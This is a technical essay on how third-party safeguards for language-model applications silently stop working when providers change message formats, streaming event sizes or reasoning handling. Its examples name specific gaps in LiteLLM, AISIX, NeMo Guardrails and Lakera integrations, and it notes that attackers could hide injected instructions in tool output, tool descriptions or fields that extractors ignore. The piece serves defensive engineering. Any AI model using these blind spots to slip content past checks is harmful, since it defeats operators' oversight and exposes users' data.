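# AI safeguards that depend on undocumented behavior of model providers

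## How a third-party safeguard depends on a model provider

Most applications built on a large language model send each request to a provider, the company that runs the model, and receive the model's response. Many of these applications also use a safeguard, which is software that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and can block, alter or report them. Vendors usually call this a guardrail. It might remove personal data before a request leaves the company, catch instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or withhold a harmful answer.

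The safeguard often comes from a third company, which controls neither the application nor the model. It processes messages in a format set by the model provider, who can change the format or the model without knowing that the safeguard exists. The safeguard can therefore stop protecting the application even if the safeguard itself hasn't changed.

### Messages, blocks and streams

An API (application programming interface) is the set of rules by which one program asks another for something: where to send the request, what to put in it, and what form the answer takes. Language model APIs mostly exchange JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and their values, in which a value can itself be a list or a further set of named fields. Here is a short answer from an imaginary shop assistant, in the format that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses:

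```json
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "I'll send the receipt now." },
    { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "send_email",
      "input": { "to": "someone@example.com",
                 "body": "Paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111" } }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "tool_use"
}
```

The `content` field holds a list of content blocks, and each block's `type` determines how a program should read the rest of it. In the example, the first block is ordinary text and the second is a tool call. A model cannot send email by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, and the application's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) carries out the operation and returns the result to the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool call block has an `id` for matching the result to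 the call, the `name` of the tool, and an `input` object. The card number in the example is in the `input`, so a safeguard that read only the text blocks would miss it.

For plain text in a request, Anthropic accepts `content` as either a string or a list containing one text block, and treats the two as equivalent. Code that expects a string will work until a client sends a list.

Long answers take time to generate, so providers can also send them as streamed responses, in pieces called stream events. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* describes the order of these events. The first event opens the message. Each content block then has a start event, "delta" events that carry the content, and a stop event. The last events close the message. Each delta includes its block's number, and the receiving program joins the pieces. In one published example, the model says it will check the weather in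 San Francisco and then calls a weather tool. The announcement takes 13 deltas. The tool's input takes six, one of them empty, and two of them split "Francisco," into "Francisc" and "o,".

### One request and five assumptions

An application can send a user's request to a gateway, a proxy that forwards requests to one or more providers and runs safeguards on the way. In the AISIX gateway, which API7's *Guardrail Behavior* documents, an input check runs before the request reaches the provider, and an output check runs before the answer reaches the application. If either check blocks, the request or answer goes no further.

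The check can run inside the gateway or at another company. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes a general interface for connecting another company's safeguard to the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM extracts the text and images from the request, sends them to the safeguard's address, and waits for one of three responses: BLOCKED, NONE, or GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED, which comes with altered text. LiteLLM then enforces the decision.

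At five steps on this path, the safeguard works only if someone else's behavior has not changed since the developers wrote the code.

1. Extracting the text. The extractor is the part of the safeguard that picks out what to check. In effect it holds a list of places where text can occur, and for the receipt message that list has to include the inputs of tool calls. The assumption is that the list is complete. A new block type makes it incomplete.

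2. Assembling streamed pieces. The code has to recognize every event that carries text and join the pieces correctly, and it needs enough of the text in hand when the check runs. A filter that searched each delta separately for "Francisco" would have found the word in the model's announcement and missed it in the tool call.

3. Obtaining a verdict. The text goes to a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, or to a judge model, which is a language model asked to decide whether the text breaks a policy. Either way the safeguard must be able to parse what comes back. That is easy enough with a fixed set of three words. A judge model writes its answer as text, though, and its next version may word or format the answer differently. If the judge runs at a second provider, the safeguard now depends on two.

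4. Comparing a score. Many classifiers return a number instead of a yes or no. The moderation models of OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, give each category of harm a score between 0 and 1, and a safeguard acts when the score passes a threshold; LiteLLM's sample configuration uses 0.8. The assumption is that 0.8 still means what it meant when somebody picked it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

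5. Acting on the result. The action must still be possible when the verdict arrives. OpenAI can return moderation scores together with a generated answer, but if the answer streams, the scores come only after the full output is available. An application that has been displaying the pieces as they came has nothing left to withhold.

### What providers promise, what they leave open, and what users merely observe

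Some of these assumptions are riskier than others, because providers commit to only some of their systems' behavior. Every request to Anthropic's API specifies a version, and *API versions* states that Anthropic will keep existing input and output parameters within a version. An extractor that reads the `text` field of a text block therefore relies on behavior that Anthropic has committed to preserve within that version.

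The page's version history illustrates why the promise matters. In the oldest version, each streamed event repeated the whole answer so far: " Hello", then " Hello my", then " Hello my name". From version 2023-06-01, each event carries only the new words. A safeguard that checked only the latest event would have covered the whole answer so far under the old version, but only a fragment under the new one. However, the change came with a new version number, which gave developers a reason to check for it.

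Providers document other behavior but warn that it may change. Anthropic says it may add new types of streaming event, and OpenAI's *API Overview* classifies new event types, new fields and a different order of fields as backwards-compatible changes. When Anthropic's current models write a tool input, they finish one complete key and value before emitting any of it, and the API then splits that into several deltas. Anthropic explains that it does this so the format can support finer pieces from future models. A developer who relies on each value being complete before its first piece arrives is therefore relying on documented behavior, but has been given notice that it may change.

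A safeguard can also depend on behavior that users have only observed, such as the size of text pieces. In Anthropic's weather example, a piece is a word or a punctuation mark, but in a web search example from the same documentation, one piece is " the current weather in New York City for you". Code can also depend on the position of the answer. In a simple exchange the text is the first block, so code that reads only the first block works, perhaps for a long time. It fails when somebody switches on thinking, because the model's reasoning then arrives in the first block and the answer in the second. In the web search example, blocks 0 and 3 contain text, and the block numbers go up to at least 17.

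Strictly speaking, only this last kind is undocumented. For a safeguard, however, the important distinction is whether the provider has promised to keep a behavior. "Undocumented behavior" is a convenient name for any behavior that users can observe without such a promise.

Developers usually come to rely on such behavior without deciding to, by writing code that happens to work. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, spent years improving the company's core C++ libraries and found that even the simplest change caused failures in some distant system. His colleague Titus Winters named this observation Hyrum's law. Under the law, as worded in the book *Software Engineering at Google*, once an API has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody," regardless of what the contract promises.

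The book illustrates this with hash tables, a way of storing items that returns them in a seemingly arbitrary order. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, but some programs do anyway, so a few programming languages randomize it. Some code now uses the randomized order as a poor random-number generator and would break if the order stopped being random.

Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb from a company with an enormous number of internal users. It might not hold for an API with a dozen customers, but the large model providers have far more than that. The law doesn't address whether anyone notices when a change breaks something, and a broken safeguard is more likely to go unnoticed than most other broken software.

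### Why the failures are silent

If an application loses a field it needs, its users get a blank screen and somebody complains. A safeguard has no users who would notice the loss. Most traffic is harmless, so a working safeguard normally outputs "nothing found", and one that has stopped reading the traffic outputs the same thing.

A minimal Python safeguard in LiteLLM's documentation shows how naturally this happens. The program returns BLOCKED if any of the extracted texts contains a forbidden word. It then examines any tools, tool calls and messages, and its last line returns NONE, which approves the request. If the request is empty, every loop runs zero times and the program returns NONE. It also skips tool-call arguments that are not valid JSON. This is teaching code, and it would be unfair to hold it to a higher standard, but looking for bad content and otherwise approving is the obvious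 way to structure a safeguard.

Error settings do not help much when a safeguard receives empty text. Operators can usually choose whether a safeguard fails open, which lets traffic through when a check cannot be completed, or fails closed, which blocks it. A check of empty text completes normally, so neither setting applies.

OpenAI's Responses API stores text under different names than the older chat interface does, and LiteLLM's shared extraction code did not look under those names. According to LiteLLM's release note *v1.91.3*, text safeguards on the Responses API had been "scanning an empty payload". A better classifier would not have helped, because it would not have received the text either. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* lists the integrations that relied on the shared code: AIM, Lakera v2, Cato, Lasso, Repello, IBM, Azure Content Safety, and LiteLLM's own secret detection for enterprise customers.

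Logs can also fail to show that a check never ran. No safeguard in AISIX covers the routes for uploading and downloading files, and the usage record for such a request has empty evidence fields with no marker for the missing check. AISIX also passes on, unscanned, any streamed event that is valid JSON but of a type it does not recognize. API7 chose this behavior because refusing such events would cut off correct responses, and to its credit, it documents both gaps. Moderation scores can be ambiguous in a similar way. Several of OpenAI's moderation categories, including harassment, support only text, and an image submitted alone gets a score of 0 in those categories. The 0 means that the model did not assess the image for harassment, but a program that compares the score with a threshold will treat it as a clean result.

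### Protection as a product of three shares

A small model makes it easier to compare these failures. Let

- r be the share of harmful text that reaches the check,
- d be the share of that text which the check recognizes as harmful, and
- a be the share of the recognized text on which the safeguard acts.

Then the share of harmful text that the safeguard stops is roughly

protection ≈ r × d × a.

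Extraction and assembly mostly determine r, the verdict and the threshold determine d, and the last step determines a. With r = 0.98, d = 0.95 and a = 0.99, the product is about 0.92. The model is crude because it treats all harmful text as equally bad and ignores harmless text that the safeguard blocks by mistake, but it is good enough to show where the risk lies.

If the vendor improves the classifier and raises d from 0.95 to 0.99, protection rises from 0.92 to 0.96. If instead 30% of the traffic moves to a new endpoint that the extractor cannot read, r drops to 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69, and protection drops to about 0.65. If all the traffic moves, r and protection are both zero, however accurate the classifier is. LiteLLM's text safeguards had an r of zero on the Responses API. A benchmark that feeds examples straight to the classifier would not detect these drops, because its examples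 bypass the extractor, which amounts to assuming that r is 1.

The calculation also assumes that harmful text is spread over the traffic like any other text. That seems reasonable for accidents, such as a customer pasting in a card number, but too optimistic for attackers. An attacker who learns which part of a message the extractor ignores will put all the harmful text there, so r is close to zero for that attacker's traffic even if the average over all users looks acceptable.

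### The same problem in network intrusion detection

Security researchers met this difficulty long before language models. A network intrusion detector copies the packets that travel over a network, reassembles them, and searches them for signs of attack. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out that the packets' effect depends on how the receiving machine treats them, which the detector can only predict. If the prediction is wrong, the detector and the machine reassemble the packets into different texts.

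Ptacek and Newsham give the example of a detector that looks for the string "phf" in web requests, a sign of a known attack. The attacker sends the letters of the request in separate packets and mixes in extra packets that the detector accepts and the web server rejects. The server assembles a request for "phf", while the detector assembles one for "pleasedontdetecttthisforme" and raises no alarm. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. In the reverse case, evasion, the server accepts packets that the detector rejects, so the attacker can slip them past the detector. They tried their attacks on four of the most popular products of the time, and all four were vulnerable to every type.

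An extractor that skips a block the application goes on to use is in the same position as the evaded detector, with two differences. Ptacek and Newsham's attacks required an attacker to forge packets to make the detector and the receiving machine disagree, whereas a provider can cause the same disagreement for all its customers with a routine release. The detector also often lacked the information to do better, such as whether a machine had run out of memory and dropped a packet. A gateway usually has the complete message but lacks instructions for which parts to read, and a vendor can add those fairly quickly once somebody notices the gap.

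## Finding and rewriting the text to be checked

A classifier takes plain text, but requests and responses are nested structures, so the extractor has to extract the text from them. Some safeguards also redact, replacing sensitive text with a placeholder instead of blocking the message. These safeguards also need code that puts the altered text back in the right place. For both tasks, developers have to know where the provider puts text in these structures.

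### How an extractor works

LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints* contains a template for connecting a new message format to the gateway's safeguards. On a request, the template code does the following:

1. It looks up the field `messages`. If the field is missing, it returns the request unchanged.
2. It goes through the messages and reads the `content` of each. If the content is a string, the code adds it to a list of texts. If the content is a list of blocks, the code adds the `text` field of every block that has one.
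3. Next to each text, it records the number of the message and the block that the text came from.
4. It sends all the texts to the safeguard in one call, which costs one round trip instead of many and lets the safeguard judge the whole conversation. If it found no texts, it skips the call.
5. It writes the returned texts into the recorded positions.

If the `messages` field is missing, a message has no `content`, a block has no `text`, or a list is empty, the text goes on to the model unchecked and without an error. This is sensible when there is no text to check. For example, an assistant message that only calls a tool often has no content. But the code cannot distinguish such a message from one that keeps its text in a field the developer didn't know about.

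### The same conversation in two formats

OpenAI has two main interfaces for generating text, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a file, and the tool that reads the file returns a card number. In Chat Completions, the tool output looks like this:

```json
{ "role": "tool", "tool_call_id": "call_1",
  "content": "Card on file: 4111 1111 1111 1111" }
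```

In Responses, the same output looks like this:

```json
{ "type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1",
  "output": "Card on file: 4111 1111 1111 1111" }
```

The other texts move as well:

| Text | Place in Chat Completions | Place in Responses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, "Summarize notes.txt." | `messages[0].content` | `input[0].content[0].text` |
| The arguments of the tool call | `messages[1].tool_calls[0].function.arguments` | `input[1].arguments` |
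| The tool output | `messages[2].content` | `input[2].output` |

LiteLLM's template finds the user's request and the tool output in the Chat Completions request. The Responses request has no `messages` field, so the template stops at the first step and finds nothing.

A developer who notices this might change `messages` to `input`. The template then finds the user's request, because it accepts any content block with a `text` field. (An extractor that required the block type `text` would miss the request too, because Responses uses `input_text`.) The template still misses the tool output, which has an `output` field and no `content`. This half-repaired version is arguably more dangerous than the broken one, because a developer who tests it by typing a forbidden word will see the request blocked and conclude that the safeguard works.

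The Responses API also accepts `input` as a plain string. Given a string, the half-repaired version would crash, which somebody would at least notice. Python would go through the string one character at a time, and a character has no `content` to look up.

### Documented gaps

The Responses API gap that LiteLLM closed in its July 2026 patch releases was of this kind. The eight affected integrations all collected text with the same helper functions. In v1.90.4, LiteLLM extended those functions to three kinds of item in a Responses request (`message`, `function_call` and `function_call_output`) and three types of text part (`text`, `input_text` and `output_text`). The change was made in pull request 32542, "walk Responses-API text taxonomy in shared content helpers".

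If the `messages` field is missing, the common Python expression `data.get("messages", [])` returns an empty list. The safeguard vendor's service then receives a valid request with an empty payload.

It is less clear how long the gap lasted, because the release notes contain no start date. LiteLLM wrote that safeguards "once again" see the text, which suggests that they had read it before. In October 2025, LiteLLM had already added support for the Responses API to a newer, unified way of running safeguards, but integrations that process the raw request with their own code did not necessarily benefit. The gap might have survived because some of the best-known products used such integrations.

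Running classifiers from different vendors one after the other, so that each catches what the other misses, is a common precaution. A company that did this with Lakera and Azure Content Safety would have had no protection from either on this endpoint, because LiteLLM's shared helpers extracted the text for both.

The endpoint matters more now than it did in July. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which supports tool calling only through the Responses API, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same requirement for GPT-6.1 Sol and the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI also shut down its Assistants API on August 26 and directed users to Responses. Operators who had installed LiteLLM's fix by then had coverage for the incoming traffic, while those on an older version would have lost coverage by adopting a new model.

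The traffic that moves is also the riskier part, because text from strangers enters a conversation through tool output. Suppose 40% of an application's requests use tools, but 80% of the malicious instructions it receives arrive in tool output. If all the tool traffic moves to an endpoint that the extractor cannot read, r (the share of harmful text that reaches the check) falls by at least 80%, from 0.98 to below 0.2, even though only 40% of requests moved.

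Some gaps remain after the fix. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* describes a test of Lakera v2 on version 1.110.3 of the gateway, with these results for the main text endpoints:

| Endpoint | Text checked in the request | Text checked in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | User messages | The assistant's text, if the response does not stream |
| Responses | `input` as a string, and `input_text` blocks | None |
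| Anthropic Messages | User text blocks, but not the `system` field | None |

The check also covered the input text for embeddings, moderation, speech and image generation. The Responses field `instructions` holds a developer's standing orders to the model. Lakera's integration includes this field when it builds its inspection request, but a test request with flagged text only in that field still reached the provider. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, `instructions` may be a string or a list drawn from about 35 kinds of item, so code that handles the string may not handle every form the field can take.

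Anai-Guo (2026) reported a similar gap for Anthropic's format in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks*. A tool result block in that format stores its text in a field named `content`, but LiteLLM's general extraction code read only the field named `text`. According to the report, file reads, API responses and database rows therefore bypassed every safeguard built on LiteLLM's general interface. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises developers to use only tool result blocks for files that the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust. A developer who followed this advice would have put all the untrusted files where these safeguards did not check.

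### Changes in 2026 that can hide text

The gaps above are documented failures of particular products. The next table lists changes that would cause a safeguard to miss text if it read only the older fields. This is an inference from the formats, which do not show whether any product missed the text. Most of the table's dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

| Change | Date in 2026 | Opt-in? | What an older extractor can miss |
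|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic allows tool definitions inside messages | September 22 | Yes, with a beta header | Tool descriptions outside the `tools` field |
| Anthropic keeps the conversation in a message thread | November 2 | Yes, with a beta header | Earlier messages, which the client no longer sends |
| Anthropic summarizes a conversation on demand | September 14 | Yes, with a beta header | The summary in a `compaction` block |
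| Models write programs that call tools | Early 2026 (Claude), July 9 (GPT-5.6) | Yes on Claude, but without a beta header | Values that exist only while the program runs |
| Anthropic omits the text of the model's reasoning | With each new model | No, though developers can request a summary | All the readable reasoning |
| Anthropic empties file names in the Compliance API's activity feed | September 24 | No | Names of files, project documents and artifacts |

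An attacker who controls a tool can hide instructions in its description, which the model reads. On three endpoints, LiteLLM passes the request's tools to safeguards. But Anthropic's new beta also allows a tool definition to arrive mid-conversation in a `tool_addition` block, and code that reads only the top-level `tools` field would miss it.

With message threads, each message still crosses the gateway once, so a safeguard that judges messages one at a time still works as before, but one that looks for an attack spread over several messages loses the context. This already happens with conversations that OpenAI stores. TrustGuard, a safeguard that NeuralTrust connects to LiteLLM, treats each request as a separate session unless the caller sends a session key. A developer can continue a stored OpenAI conversation by sending only `previous_response_id`, which TrustGuard does not accept as a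 session key.

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary that the model writes. When Anthropic's API triggers compaction at a size limit, it drops every block before the summary and continues from there, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. The safeguard has normally checked the original messages already, which leaves the narrower risk that a malicious instruction it missed can return in different words, inside a block type that the extractor doesn't know. A user, Julien-Abulfeda, reported that even Anthropic's own Python library labeled compaction blocks in streamed responses as text blocks. In OpenAI's Responses API, developers can turn on compaction with a request setting, as OpenAI's *Compaction* shows. In OpenAI's Agents API, compaction has run in the background by default since October 30.

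In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools. If the program contains `send(to=customer.email)`, the address is not in the program's text, so a safeguard that checks only the program cannot find it. According to Hackage's *Changelog for claude-1.3.1*, a list of changes to a Haskell library for Claude, programmatic tool calling no longer requires a beta header.

A gateway could refuse any request whose beta header isn't on an approved list, which would keep out new formats until its developers have updated the extractor. But this works only while a feature is in beta, and it can also fail when requests pass through a second gateway. For several Claude Fable 5.1 features, OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers, detects the use of the feature and adds the header itself, so a filter placed before OpenRouter would receive the request without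 the header.

The two changes that are not opt-in are harder to avoid. Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return a summary of their reasoning by default. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the models that return an empty field instead, including Opus 4.7 and every model from Claude 5 on. After an upgrade to one of these models, a safeguard that searched the reasoning for signs of a planned violation would receive an empty string and find nothing wrong. The message still contains the full reasoning, but it is encrypted in a field named `signature`, so no third party can read it.

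Safeguard vendors can narrow their coverage as well. API7 changed its AISIX gateway so that output checks no longer cover the model's reasoning, which three kinds of route had scanned "incidentally". On those routes, a rule no longer blocks a response if the forbidden term appears only in the reasoning. API7 also warns that when clients send reasoning items back on the Responses route, AISIX can mask the readable summary, but the provider still receives the encrypted copy with the original content.

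The activity feed is a log that companies use to monitor their employees' use of Claude. Anthropic now leaves the file name and title fields empty or omits them, even for activities recorded before the change. A monitoring rule that raises an alarm for file names containing "payroll" would therefore stop working. Companies can still look up each name by its ID with a separately authorized key, so the rule is easy to repair once someone notices the problem.

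### Writing redacted text back

Redaction adds more assumptions, because the safeguard must return the right text to the right place. LiteLLM's template matches texts by position, so the first returned text goes to the first recorded place, and so on. If the safeguard returns the texts in another order, they end up in the wrong messages. If it returns too few, the template leaves the remaining originals in place, and the request goes out partly redacted. If it returns none, perhaps because the vendor has renamed the `texts` field, the request goes out unredacted.

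Anai-Guo's repair for Anthropic's tool results initially had a related mistake. It correctly read the tool output from `content`, but the existing code wrote the redacted version to `text`, which added an unnecessary field and left the secret in the original one. After an automated reviewer pointed this out, Anai-Guo added a third number to the recorded position to identify the block inside the tool result. Another review comment concerned operators who exempt tool messages from checking. The exemption applied only to messages with the role `tool`, but Anthropic's tool results are inside user messages, so the repair would have started scanning text that those operators had excluded.

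So for a single type of block, the developer had to change how the code reads the block, how it writes the block back, and which exemptions apply. Forgetting to change how the code writes the block back would have been hard to notice, because the safeguard would have found the secret, reported a successful redaction, and sent the secret anyway.

When the write-back is unsafe, a product can block the text instead. Lakera's integration does this in masking mode if a message contains anything other than a plain string, or if a Responses request has an `instructions` field. On AISIX's passthrough routes, which forward the provider's own format, the built-in detector for personal data forwards the text unmasked, while the Lakera and Presidio safeguards block it. Blocking will annoy some users, but they will report the problem.

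### Redaction and the history check

Since November 9, 2026, redaction can also make a request fail. On that date Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which checks a conversation's history for every account. Claude returns its reasoning in thinking blocks, which the client sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from them. The API ties each block to the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before it. If any of these has changed, the API by default rejects the request with a 400 error that includes the words "The block is bound to a different conversation".

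According to *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic support article with the same title as the developer page, some companies train their own models on Claude's reasoning without permission. The check is meant to stop them from editing the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies by default only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, so an older account may first encounter it when it switches to Fable 5.2.

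Redaction doesn't always cause an error. Suppose the gateway replaces a card number in a user's first message with `[CARD]`. Claude reasons about the redacted message, and Anthropic ties the thinking block to that version. The user's application still has the original message and sends it again with the next question. If the gateway makes exactly the same replacement, the histories match and the request succeeds.

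It follows from the rule that the request fails whenever the replacement differs, which could happen for several reasons:

- The safeguard may check only new text. AISIX has a setting, `latest_turn`, under which it leaves older messages as the client sent them. The card number would then go to Anthropic with the second request, and the error might be the first sign of the leak.
- The vendor may update the detector during a conversation, so that it redacts something in an old message that it had previously let through.
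- The placeholders may change from one request to the next, for example because the safeguard numbers them or makes them up at random.
- Somebody may delete a secret from the stored conversation after Claude has already answered.

The most thorough remedy is for the application to store the redacted conversation and only ever add to it. If the application cannot do this, the gateway can save its replacement for each text and reuse it whenever the same text comes back. The replacements then stay the same even when the vendor updates the detector, but the gateway also keeps repeating the old detector's mistakes.

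When an operator has to remove sensitive text later, Anthropic advises removing every thinking block after the text's first appearance. This avoids the error. It also helps protect privacy, because the model may have repeated the secret in its reasoning, and nobody outside Anthropic can read the encrypted copy to check.

Developers can also set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block`, which currently requires a beta header. The API then discards the affected thinking blocks and answers without them. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because it can significantly increase the number of output tokens. Retrying the same request does not help. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the error usually ends with a sentence naming what changed, but developers should not write code that depends on its wording.

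Server-side context editing and compaction never trigger the error. They can shorten a conversation but do not replace redaction, because the text must reach Anthropic's servers before Anthropic can remove it.

An operator can find the problem before switching models. With the beta header, the API's responses list each thinking block that failed the check, even on accounts where Anthropic lets the block through. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes another tool, which compares two consecutive requests and reports where they first differ, so it can point to the safeguard's edit. Checking early is worthwhile because if the errors first appear in production, somebody will probably be tempted to turn off redaction, which is the quickest way to stop them.

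OpenAI's API may require similar work. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed how the Responses API preserves reasoning after a client edits the start of a conversation, and it recommends that developers update their integrations.

### Three ways to write an extractor

LiteLLM's template reads a list of known fields. An extractor can instead collect every string in the message's structure, or ignore the structure and scan the raw body.

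| | Known fields | Every string | Raw body |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Few | More, from identifiers, signatures and encoded files | Most, since field names count too |
| Cost | Little text to check, but new work for every format change | More text to check, less maintenance | Most text to check, least maintenance |
| Blind spots | Any new field or block type | Text in encoded or encrypted form, and phrases split between strings | The same, and text that JSON writes as escape codes |
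| Redaction | Precise | Possible, but may damage identifiers and signed blocks | Hard to do safely |

Encoded files can cause false alarms when they happen to contain a blocklisted word. Programs usually put images into JSON as base64, a long string made from 64 characters. If the characters are roughly random and the check ignores case, each position matches a given letter with probability 2/64, or 1/32. A four-letter word therefore begins at a given position with probability (1/32)⁴, about one in a million, so an image that takes up a megabyte would contain it about once on average. Anthropic raised its maximum request size from 32 MB to 128 MB in October 2026, and a 128 MB request full of images would produce more than a hundred false alarms for each four-letter word. A six-letter word would appear about once per gigabyte on average.

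The raw scan is particularly vulnerable to escape codes. JSON lets a client write the letter "p" as `\u0070`. A raw scan for "phf", the string from Ptacek and Newsham's intrusion detection example, would miss `\u0070hf`, although the provider decodes it to "phf" before the model reads it. The walk over every string has a milder version of this problem with tool arguments, which are often JSON inside a string, so the extractor has to decode them a second time.

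Agents usually send the whole conversation with every request, so repeated scanning adds to the processing in all three designs. If a conversation has 50 turns of equal length, a safeguard that checks everything each time processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns' worth of text. Checking only the new text would mean processing 50 turns' worth, about 96% less, but for redaction this has the drawback described above, since AISIX forwards the older messages unmasked.

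AISIX combines two of the designs on its passthrough routes. It extracts the known fields if it recognizes the format, and scans the whole body if it finds no text in them. This fallback would have caught a complete gap like LiteLLM's, but it cannot catch a partial one because it starts only when the extractor finds nothing. In the worked example, the half-repaired extractor finds the user's request, so the fallback would not start and the card number would go through.

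A better trigger might be the amount of text left over. The extractor would read the known fields, and a second pass would go through every other string, except in fields that the developers have marked as unreadable or meaningless, such as signatures and identifiers. In the worked example, the half-repaired extractor reads 20 of the 53 characters of user text and tool output. Recording the share of text read for each endpoint would give an operator a rough running estimate of r, and a sudden fall would suggest that the format had changed.

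The list of exceptions also needs maintenance, but mistakes in it are mostly easier to notice than mistakes in an ordinary extractor. If the developers forget to add a new identifier field to the list, the second pass reports text that isn't there, and somebody looks into it. If they forget to add a new text field to an ordinary extractor, nothing alerts them. The second pass cannot find reasoning that the provider has encrypted or messages that the client no longer sends, because the request doesn't contain the readable text.

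## Checking text that arrives in pieces

A safeguard makes one decision about an answer that arrives whole, but when the answer streams, it has to decide about each piece in turn, often in the middle of a sentence. If it detects a forbidden passage one piece too late, it can stop the rest of the answer but cannot take back what the user has already read.

Operators accept this because users dislike waiting. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives timings for 20 requests to GPT-4o with NVIDIA's safeguard in place. The first text took an average of 3.68 (presumably seconds) to arrive without streaming and 0.55 with it.

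### The size of a stream event

The provider decides where to split the text. Anthropic promises to keep existing parameters within an API version, but this promise does not cover how much text each streaming event contains.

In 2023, Anthropic switched from cumulative to incremental events, so safeguards now have to join the pieces themselves. The new version also dropped the closing `data: [DONE]` event, so a safeguard that waited for this event before running its last check would never have run that check. Anthropic gave these changes a new version number, but it probably would not do so for a change in the amount of text per event.

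The best measurements of event size come from research on a different problem. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed that an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a streamed answer can often still infer the topic of the conversation from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. They recorded streams from 28 models and estimated how many tokens each event carried. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model generates text.)

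| Models | Estimated tokens per event |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek | 1.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 |

These models are old, and providers may have changed their event sizes since. But the sizes varied enough that a safeguard tuned for one provider could behave very differently with another.

Several providers changed their streams in response to the research. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same work, OpenAI and later Microsoft's Azure added a field named `obfuscation` containing random text of varying length, and Mistral added a similar one named `p`. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* shows that the field is on by default and developers can turn it off. This padding changes the number of bytes in an event but not how the answer is split,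 so it does not affect a safeguard that reads only the text field. A safeguard that searches the raw event now searches the random characters too, and one that measures its progress in bytes will run its checks too early.

McDonald and Bar Or also simulated batching, in which the provider sends several tokens at once. For most of the models they tried, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. They think Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already batch tokens for an unrelated reason, to reduce the number of network events. The fixes Microsoft describes use padding rather than batching, but any provider that still sends single tokens has a good privacy reason to put more tokens in each event, and it could do so without breaking a promise.

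### NeMo Guardrails and its 200 "tokens"

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library of safeguards, shows what such a change would do. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes three settings: `chunk_size`, which is 200 tokens by default, `context_size`, which is 50 tokens, and `stream_first`, which is true. The library processes a stream as follows:

1. A buffer collects text until it holds `chunk_size` tokens.
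2. If `stream_first` is true, the library sends the new text to the user and then checks it. If it is false, the check comes first.
3. The library keeps the last `context_size` tokens and puts them in front of the next batch, so that the check can recognize a passage that crosses the boundary.
4. If a check blocks the text, the library sends an error object in JSON and ends the stream.

By default, users receive text before the safeguard has checked it. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that objectionable text might already have reached the user when the error arrives, and leaves the calling application to handle it. NVIDIA's sample client prints each piece as it arrives, with a comment showing where the developer should add a test for the error object. Without that test, an application may leave the offending text on the screen.

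The default also seems to save less time than one would expect. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemoguardrails.rails.llm.llmrails*, the library forwards text only when the buffer hands over a batch, whichever way `stream_first` is set. The user waits for the batch in both cases, and early release saves only the duration of the check. If a check takes half a second, the operator has given up the chance to withhold anything in return for half a second per batch. (*Stream Smarter and Safer* describes text reaching the user as the model generates it. NVIDIA's timings fit that description better, so the hosted version may work differently.)

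A developer who passes `stream_first=False` to the function that runs the checks still gets unchecked text unless somebody also changes the configuration. The function combines the argument with the configured value using Python's `or`, and the configured value is `True` by default, so the result is true.

NVIDIA gives the sizes in tokens, but the buffer actually counts stream events. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*, the buffer takes in "individual string chunks from the LLM stream". tgasser-nv (2026), in *feat(iorails): IORails support for streaming output rails*, which brought streamed output checks to another part of the library, shows the same buffer collecting chunks until their number reaches `chunk_size`, and each chunk is the text of one event. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Streaming Responses* likewise passes each OpenAI delta to the safeguard as one token.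 With a provider that sends one token per event, the two counts agree. With other providers they do not:

| Tokens per event | New text per batch | Text carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 tokens | 50 tokens |
| 6.0 | 1,200 tokens | 300 tokens |
| 17.7 | 3,540 tokens | 885 tokens |
| 55.3 | 11,060 tokens | 2,765 tokens |

Suppose a provider moves from 1 to 17.7 tokens per event. A 1,000-token answer now arrives in about 57 events, so the buffer never fills. The library holds the answer until the stream ends, sends all of it to the user, and only then runs its single check. Users might complain that streaming has stopped working but would have no reason to connect this with the safeguard. For longer answers, a batch could also exceed a small classifier's input limit.

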